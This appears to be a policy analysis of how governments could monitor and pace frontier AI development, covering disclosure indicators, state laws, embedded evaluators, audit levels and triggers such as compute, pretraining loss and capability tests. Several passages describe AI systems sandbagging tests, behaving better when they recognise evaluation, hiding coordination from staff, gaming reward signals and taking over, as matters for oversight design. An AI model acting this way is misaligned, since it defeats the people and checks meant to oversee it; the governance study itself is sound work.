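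| Tests of oversight | Percentage of staged sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring catches | Whether the monitoring would work when needed |
| Incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing |

Each of these measures is ambiguous alone. Compute's share of spending also rises when chips become more expensive. Reported incidents could fall because models behave better or because the company has become worse at catching incidents. The measures are more useful together. If AI plays a growing part in major decisions while defects in its work increase, something is probably wrong.

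The spending figures would also inform the dispute over whether progress can keep accelerating. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues explain that better estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, require data on how companies divide spending among researchers, compute for experiments and compute for AI systems that do research. Outsiders now have to infer much of this.

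Companies could report some indicators almost at once, such as researcher numbers and compute's share of spending. Tracing defects is harder, since a company would have to label AI-generated work and record who reviewed it. Because this information can be commercially sensitive, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments on spending, compute use, AI's role in major decisions and subversion incidents, possibly as industry-wide totals. Those totals would protect secrets, but they could hide the most important case, one company pulling far ahead of the rest.

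*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a different objection. The indicators have no threshold for excessive automation, so a government could receive all of them every quarter and still not know when to act. This is a good reason not to turn them directly into legal limits, but a weaker reason not to collect them, because nobody can choose a sensible limit without knowing the indicators' usual values.

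### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, go further on internal use than most AI laws. Both require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developers must send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. However, both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public reports that they require for new models depend on outside release. Kwon and Casper compare the provisions:

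| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the companies covered | No register | Developers register and renew every two years |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires an anonymous channel | No equivalent provision |
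| Independent check on risk summaries | None | None |

Both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how heavily the company depends on the results, so a developer can choose the reading that suits it.

The lack of any independent check is a more serious gap. Regulators get summaries without the underlying test data or incident logs, and have no technical means of checking their accuracy. Officials can use New York's register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running internally. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need to know about a system before they can ask the right questions about it. European regulators have a similar difficulty because the most detailed reports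 under the EU's rules also depend on a model reaching the market.

Illinois has partly closed this gap. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. At the rate METR has measured, time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual audits. Annual audits can therefore establish whether a company follows its procedures, but they cannot give much warning of an acceleration in AI progress.

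### Degrees of access

Outsiders can learn about a company by reading what it publishes, asking it questions, testing its models, or working inside it. What they learn can vary greatly depending on the method.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to a doubling from anyone who wanted to use that as a threshold.

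Direct questions can produce more information if they are specific. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered February and March, includes companies' statements about their own use of AI. OpenAI reported using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google reported using it in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task", as quoted by Chan and colleagues. A regulator would need to know how much Google uses AI for each kind of task.

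Reviewing a company's documents can expose poor reasoning. When METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The review was a useful check on an honest company's mistakes, but a dishonest company would be harder to catch. METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

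Outsiders can gather their own evidence by testing a model, but until recently they often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

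Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound. An embedded evaluator might also have missed the problem, since OpenAI's own employees had full access and didn't notice the agents' shared message board for months.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training process as well as its finished products. Amodei sees this as the step that would make any promise to slow down verifiable.

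METR had already begun a temporary version of this arrangement in August, when it started assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's employee-like access had begun. The company had pledged in the White House Accord that September to use outside auditors or evaluators, and it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic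 cannot veto publication of their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

How much confidence such an arrangement should inspire depends on what the evaluators can examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this explicit:

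- **Level 1, limited assurance.** Over weeks or a few months, auditors test one system from the outside and see a small amount of private information about it. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was among the first audits of this kind.
- **Level 2, moderate assurance.** Over months at least, auditors get partial access to the workings of the main systems, together with compute records, internal safety documents and interviews across the company. They repeat some of the company's own tests.
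- **Level 3, high assurance.** A lead auditor stays for years with full access to the models, more extensive continuous monitoring and authority to examine any area of concern.
- **Level 4, very high assurance.** Continuous verification covers the company's systems, hardware and management closely enough to detect active deception. The paper calls this "treaty-grade".

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes but are unlikely to find deliberate fraud. This will matter more if a company has to prove that it is obeying a costly limit on development, because it will then have a reason to cheat.

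Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a favourable finding about one system can be misleading. An auditor might confirm that a flagship product is safe but never examine an internal tool with wider permissions. Audit findings should also lapse when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks for AI.

By these standards, METR's autumn assessment resembles level 2 in its length, interviews and access to internal data. Permanent access moves the arrangement towards level 3, but six people with no legal right to be there are not yet enough to reach it. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and similar organisations, which would gain work from its recommendations. The levels are still useful because they require an auditor to state what it could not rule out.

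### Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Chan and colleagues also mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. According to Kwon and Casper, these inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. These precedents show that an industry can function with outsiders on the premises, even when it handles dangerous materials or confidential accounts. A permanent presence also suits AI companies because their internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits to keep up.

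The comparison is much weaker on authority. A bank cannot send its government supervisor home, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic announced its terms a month later, and METR's freedom to publish its conclusions answers some of the criticism. But Anthropic still lets METR in voluntarily. A law requiring access, as Amodei proposes, would remove that weakness.

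Secrecy is also a bigger problem for METR than for bank supervisors, who keep most of what they find confidential but can make a bank change its behaviour. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can tell the public. Anthropic's redactions to the autumn assessment limited that, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

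A nuclear inspector can also compare a reading with an established safe limit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Even with good access, METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. For now, an embedded evaluator is more like a visiting researcher than an inspector. The banking and nuclear precedents therefore support building a future system with legal powers more than they justify confidence in the present one.

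### Independence, secrecy and expertise

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from the same research centre as some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture, which expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, as does Anthropic, has a less direct conflict of interest. It may judge Anthropic's models fairly, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and so has a commercial interest in AI's good reputation.

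How to pay auditors is a hard problem because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Any firm that specialised in auditing frontier AI for a fee would be in the same position. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that a public body supervise them. The AI Futures Project proposes that several assessors estimate each company's risk and that their estimates be combined using the same weights for every company. That would stop a company from shopping for the most lenient assessor, though the group still expects companies to put pressure on the process.

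Government inspectors would not depend on fees from the companies they inspect. But Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, both because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists and because the authors worry about giving one institution too much control over AI. Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, however, shows the danger of delegating too much oversight, since regulators had let Boeing certify much of its own work. Private auditing therefore needs a public authority with enough expertise to notice when the auditors are wrong.

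Trade secrets are a legitimate reason to restrict what auditors publish. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". People who want AI progress to slow down should take that reason seriously. Protecting trade secrets justifies keeping technical details from the public and competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep them secure. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Particularly sensitive material could go to a few auditors who read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals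 already have similar confidential arrangements.

A shortage of expertise may be the tightest constraint. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that access matters, but so do evaluators' skill and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. AI companies also want to hire the people who can tell whether a training method is dangerous. If a legislature ordered every frontier developer to admit a full team next month, there might not be enough qualified evaluators. Teams could combine specialists from several organisations, and Accenture's money may help to train more, but neither will produce experienced auditors quickly.

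### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that an evaluator would not know to look for. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about some violations. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires companies to give monthly updates on concerns that these employees raise anonymously. An engineer without those responsibilities who noticed a problem while training a model could fall outside these provisions. Extending them to all staff and contractors would cost little and require no scarce expertise.

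The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with employees, backed by legal protection for them and harsh penalties for companies, might be enough to check how a developer divides its compute. Interviews suit this kind of question because many people would know the answer, and a company would struggle to keep them all quiet. The project would still prefer auditors with extensive access.

Whistleblower protections are less suited to detecting what AI systems do when no one is watching, because an employee has to notice a problem, understand that it matters legally and risk their career to report it. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will see any given piece of work, so evaluators will also need direct access to the systems' logs.

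## When restrictions should start and end

A regulator with full access to a company's logs would still have to decide when the evidence justified a restriction. Officials can make much of that decision in advance by setting a trigger, which is a condition that brings a restriction into force. With a trigger in place, they don't need to win an argument about the danger during an emergency, when companies have the most to lose. But they have to choose what to measure, which gives companies a reason to influence the measurement.

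### Candidate triggers

The main candidates differ in how early they give a warning and in how a company could escape them:

| Trigger | When the evidence arrives | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Get the same capability from less compute |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Make the model look worse at predicting text |
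| Dangerous-capability tests | During or after training | Make the model underperform in the test |
| Degree of research automation | Continuously, from company records | Relabel AI's work, or keep people on as nominal supervisors |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Look less hard for incidents |
| Expert judgement | At any time | Put pressure on the experts |

Compute gives the earliest warning. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model by whether its training compute exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assume that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less compute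 than the threshold, often much less. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these models included some that advanced the frontier.

Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress. Legislators would then have to lower it again.

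Capability tests measure something closer to the harm a restriction is meant to prevent. Companies already use them in their safety frameworks, the published policies that link capability levels to safeguards. The tests have to cover internal models as well as public ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A trigger based only on public models would have missed this 6.9-point gap, which is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

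A company could also make a model underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, and the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training. But if incidents legally triggered restrictions, a company that searched carefully for misbehaviour would find more of it and face more restrictions. Legislators could reduce that penalty by counting only incidents that affect outsiders, which a company cannot avoid by failing to look, but restrictions would then start only after someone had been harmed.

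Experts can consider evidence that nobody anticipated when the rule was written, but they need time and may disagree. Their judgement therefore works better alongside a measurable trigger than in place of one. A test score or a measured acceleration in AI progress could automatically start a short restriction, during which experts could decide whether a longer one is justified.

### What a delay costs

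The time between a warning and an enforced restriction matters because capabilities keep growing during it. If capability doubles every *T* months and enforcement takes *L* months, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}$$

At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold during a six-month lag and about 100-fold if a statute takes two years. Starting from 27 hours, models could do tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks, after six months, and tasks of about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, after two years.

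Legislators can also run the calculation backwards to set the trigger. Suppose they want a restriction in force before models can complete a month's work, or about 170 hours. With a six-month lag, the trigger has to be a horizon of about 54 hours. With a two-year lag, it has to be about 1.7 hours, which the best models passed in 2025.

The calculation assumes that time horizons are a fair stand-in for capability, that officials learn of a model's abilities as soon as it has them, and that the doubling time stays constant. The last assumption has failed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October of that year. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, time horizons would grow tenfold during a six-month lag. If it doubled to 7.2 months, they would grow 1.8-fold.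 A horizon 100 times as long also doesn't make a model 100 times as dangerous. Officials can use the calculation to work out how far below a dangerous level of capability to set a trigger, but not to identify that level.

Restrictions can take effect sooner after a trigger is met if governments have already passed the law, appointed the people who will apply it and rehearsed enforcement.

### Acting early or late

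If a restriction starts early, researchers spend it on less capable systems, which teach them less and pose less risk. Waiting risks starting after the danger has arrived, or never starting. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project discussed this choice using a milestone it calls "Automated Coder", which a company reaches when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The team was confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly that point. Its members' median estimates for reaching the milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030.

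They disagreed about starting sooner, with some thinking that aggressive pacing was already clearly worthwhile and others that it would be neutral or only slightly good. Starting early mostly lengthens the period before the Automated Coder milestone and adds less time to the faster, riskier period after it. A fixed restriction also gains most of its time while AI is less capable. Time gained later is more valuable, partly because more capable AI can help with alignment research and governance.

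Waiting to impose restrictions also has risks. A government that plans to act at the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind. People may also argue about whether AI has reached that milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. Early restrictions set a precedent and give institutions practice. They could help or hurt the American lead over China. Slowing down uses up some of the lead, but if Chinese spies can steal American models, racing ahead gives them better models to steal.

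Automated Coder would make a poor legal trigger in any case, because it depends on how a company would make a hypothetical choice. Anthropic's figure of over 80% AI-written code doesn't establish whether the threshold has been met, since engineers may still be indispensable for the rest. A regulator would need something observable, such as a trial in which teams work for two weeks without human programmers.

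By November, members of the project had moved towards favouring early action. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that frontier companies should begin pacing as soon as possible. A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that strictly capping compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expected a year to be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and wanted governments to use it to set up something more durable.

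The delay calculation supports their change of view, at least for mild restrictions. A modest limit that starts a year too early loses some progress, which companies can later recover, whereas one that starts a year too late would, at METR's rate, first apply to models with time horizons ten times as long. The case for a severe early restriction is weaker, because a false alarm would cause large losses and could discredit the next warning. The whole team had already agreed in the summer that moderate pacing should be tried immediately, to learn how to do it.

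### OpenAI's proposed common limits

Pachocki proposed a different kind of trigger on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. The measure is the pretraining loss, which for a text of *N* tokens is

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

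Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. To predict the next line of a computer program, for example, it helps to track what the program is doing. Loss is also a practical trigger because it is a single number, it doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a compute threshold, it also captures improvements in algorithms.

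OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

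Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI's internal models keep improving at the recent rate, they would enter that range about two and a half months after November and reach the bottom of it about four months after November. At that rate, a procedure that took six months to enforce would be too slow.

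He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which he considers increasingly unreliable. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack the safety cases for them (structured arguments that the models are safe to use).

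Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, work differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This spreads the uncertainty in a word over more predictions, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower and its models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that the proposal was not yet specific and that adjusting for this was easy. The adjustment itself is probably easy, since researchers can measure loss per character instead, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

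The recent acceleration could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that Ord has raised the possibility and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz also points out that loss hardly changed earlier on the chart, in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. AI went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks in that time, and a trigger based on loss alone would have detected almost none of this change.

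### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made it part of a broader argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one. The essay refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress.

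Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman separately said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying there should be no limits at all. That criticism is fair if a company can raise its own limit whenever it feels more confident, but too harsh if safeguards must be in place first and someone outside the company checks them.

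Perplexity is also a poor measure for this aim. A limit set relative to people needs a scale on which people can be placed, and a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not correspond to any known level of human ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the chart. Comparisons with skilled people on real tasks, like METR's, come closer to what Altman and Brockman describe. But once models do better than every available expert, these comparisons can't measure how far ahead the models are.

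### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit could push them towards a riskier way of training.

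The evidence for the first drawback comes from models with nearly equal loss and very different abilities. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
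| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so OpenAI's figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Within OpenAI's series, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a model with high loss may still be capable.

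His argument about manipulation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to change it. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives or leave the model badly matched to the format of the test text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. The developer would give up almost nothing, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

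The formula allows an even cruder trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test text. An auditor would catch this at once, but the smaller adjustments are harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering choices. Larsen and colleagues still consider a numerical limit harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case. They would accept limits on loss as part of a larger set of rules, but they prefer other ways to slow development.

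Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to manipulate, because a company that wanted a lower score would have to make its product worse or lie about the result. That is true of products on sale, but a company could test an internal model without the best tools and settings and lose no customers, so outsiders would need to control how the test is run.

The remaining drawback of a limit is that developers, unable to improve pretraining, would probably apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. A mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Kaplan also reports that Anthropic's models with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku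 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better only while observed. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models become harder to monitor as loss falls, because it found that they can do more without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the monitoring AI systems to improve as well. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and if both are real, a limit on one stage of training will shift risk to the other stage.

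Pachocki's proposal already allows for some of this. He asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he named advances outside pretraining as a challenge. Kaplan's criticism is decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but loss could still serve as an early warning, which is how Kaplan would use it. He would add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would check the results. His preference does not obviously favor Anthropic, whose best models score higher on the index than OpenAI's public ones and might reach a shared limit first.

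A policy that combines several measures needs a rule for when they give conflicting results. Letting any one measure trigger a restriction makes false alarms more common, while requiring all of them delays the restriction until the last one is met.

### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much capability would still grow if pretraining loss stopped falling. The study covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and fitted an equation that predicts a reasoning model's Epoch index score from that loss and the model's release date. The effect of the release date shows how fast models improved for reasons other than pretraining.

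At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress without better pretraining was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. This suggests that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. If growth in time horizons slowed in the same proportion, they would double about every seven months and grow a little over threefold in a year instead of tenfold.

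Ivanov found similar results when measuring loss on code and on ordinary web text, which eases one concern about OpenAI's chart. The result is less certain for the leading companies, whose models are not in the sample. The data also come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move staff and compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models work longer on each problem, so the remaining progress could be faster than 52%. Ivanov notes that halving the pace might still be worthwhile, or even be the right amount.

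### Lifting a restriction

The condition for lifting a restriction should address the reason for imposing it. If developers stopped because they could no longer monitor their models, they should show that they can monitor them again before resuming. Pachocki's proposed milestone does this, but to make it precise, developers would have to say in advance what a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring must achieve, such as the percentage of staged sabotage attempts it must catch in models that do not write down their reasoning. Several months without incidents would be much weaker evidence, because a restricted model has fewer chances to misbehave.

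Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. If he is right, a restriction meant to last until such evidence exists will continue indefinitely or end when political support runs out. Developers can reply that they need only show that a particular danger has fallen to an agreed level. That is easier to show, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

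Ending a restriction on a set date is simpler. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has waited 14 days. But a fixed period ends even if the company hasn't finished its tests, so it suits a short precaution better than a response to a serious warning.

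The AI Futures Project's preferred eventual system is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company could proceed as long as the estimate stayed below the ceiling. Nobody would have to decide separately when to end the restriction, because it would loosen as the estimated risk fell and tighten as it rose. A company could qualify to continue by adopting safer methods or by slowing down.

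The project's illustrative ceiling is a takeover risk of about 1% a month for each company. In its example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of takeover, and regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China reduces this to around 40%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The project's assessors would also have to produce risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to calculate reliably, and METR's published report on frontier risk contains none.

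Who decides matters more when ending a restriction than when starting one, because a clear measurement can trigger a restriction but ending it usually requires judgement. A developer with a finished model waiting has a reason to find its own safeguards sufficient. A government could favour one company or punish another, and the AI Futures Project warns that this would be harder to prove when the decision depends on an assessor's judgement than when it depends on a compute limit. Both kinds of abuse would be easier to see if independent assessors published their reasons and the regulator had to explain any departure from their advice.

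Governments may also want to end a restriction because a rival is catching up. The AI Futures Project would relax its ceiling if China accelerated. That may be sensible, but a rival's progress isn't evidence that the models have become safer, so the rule should list it as a separate reason for ending the restriction. Otherwise officials will be tempted to present a competitive decision as a finding about safety.

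Even when good evidence supports lifting a restriction, lifting it all at once could cause the sudden jump in capability that Bostrom warns about. Pachocki's successive limits would reduce that jump if each approval allowed training only up to the next limit, with new tests before going further. The rule also has to specify what happens if the judges cannot agree. Expiry is a reasonable default for a short restriction started by an automatic trigger, because false alarms will be common. After a serious incident or a failed safety test, the restriction should stay in force until the developer has shown that it fixed the problem.

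## What a limit on the pace of development would restrict

A trigger determines when a restriction begins, but the restriction must also apply to something that officials can check and companies can control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's call for common limits, did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

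The AI Futures Project published the most detailed set of rules in August 2026, in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its authors spent most of a week on them and call them tentative. They propose four measures for the US government:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, or floors, of about 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research.
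3. A rule that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may assist AI research.
4. A ceiling on the risk that each company runs, as estimated by independent assessors.

They would introduce the measures in roughly this order, because the risk ceiling needs the most preparation. They would choose the floors or the model-age rule, but not both.

### A pause that keeps the computers running

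During the pause, a company could use its chips only to run its existing models for customers. It could not train models, run experiments or set AI agents to work on research, even internally. Because customers would keep their service and the company would keep its revenue, the pause would cost much less than switching off data centres.

The rule is also fairly easy to enforce, because an auditor has to establish only whether a group of chips is serving outside customers. A 100% requirement also prevents developers from shifting compute from one internal project to another. When OpenAI tightened security on its Astra model in August, most of the computing power this freed went to work on other models.

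The AI Futures Project sees two main ways companies could still make progress during a pause. They could generate training data and save it for later, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient by hand. If, during the pause, a company halved the compute it needed for each answer, it could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips afterwards.

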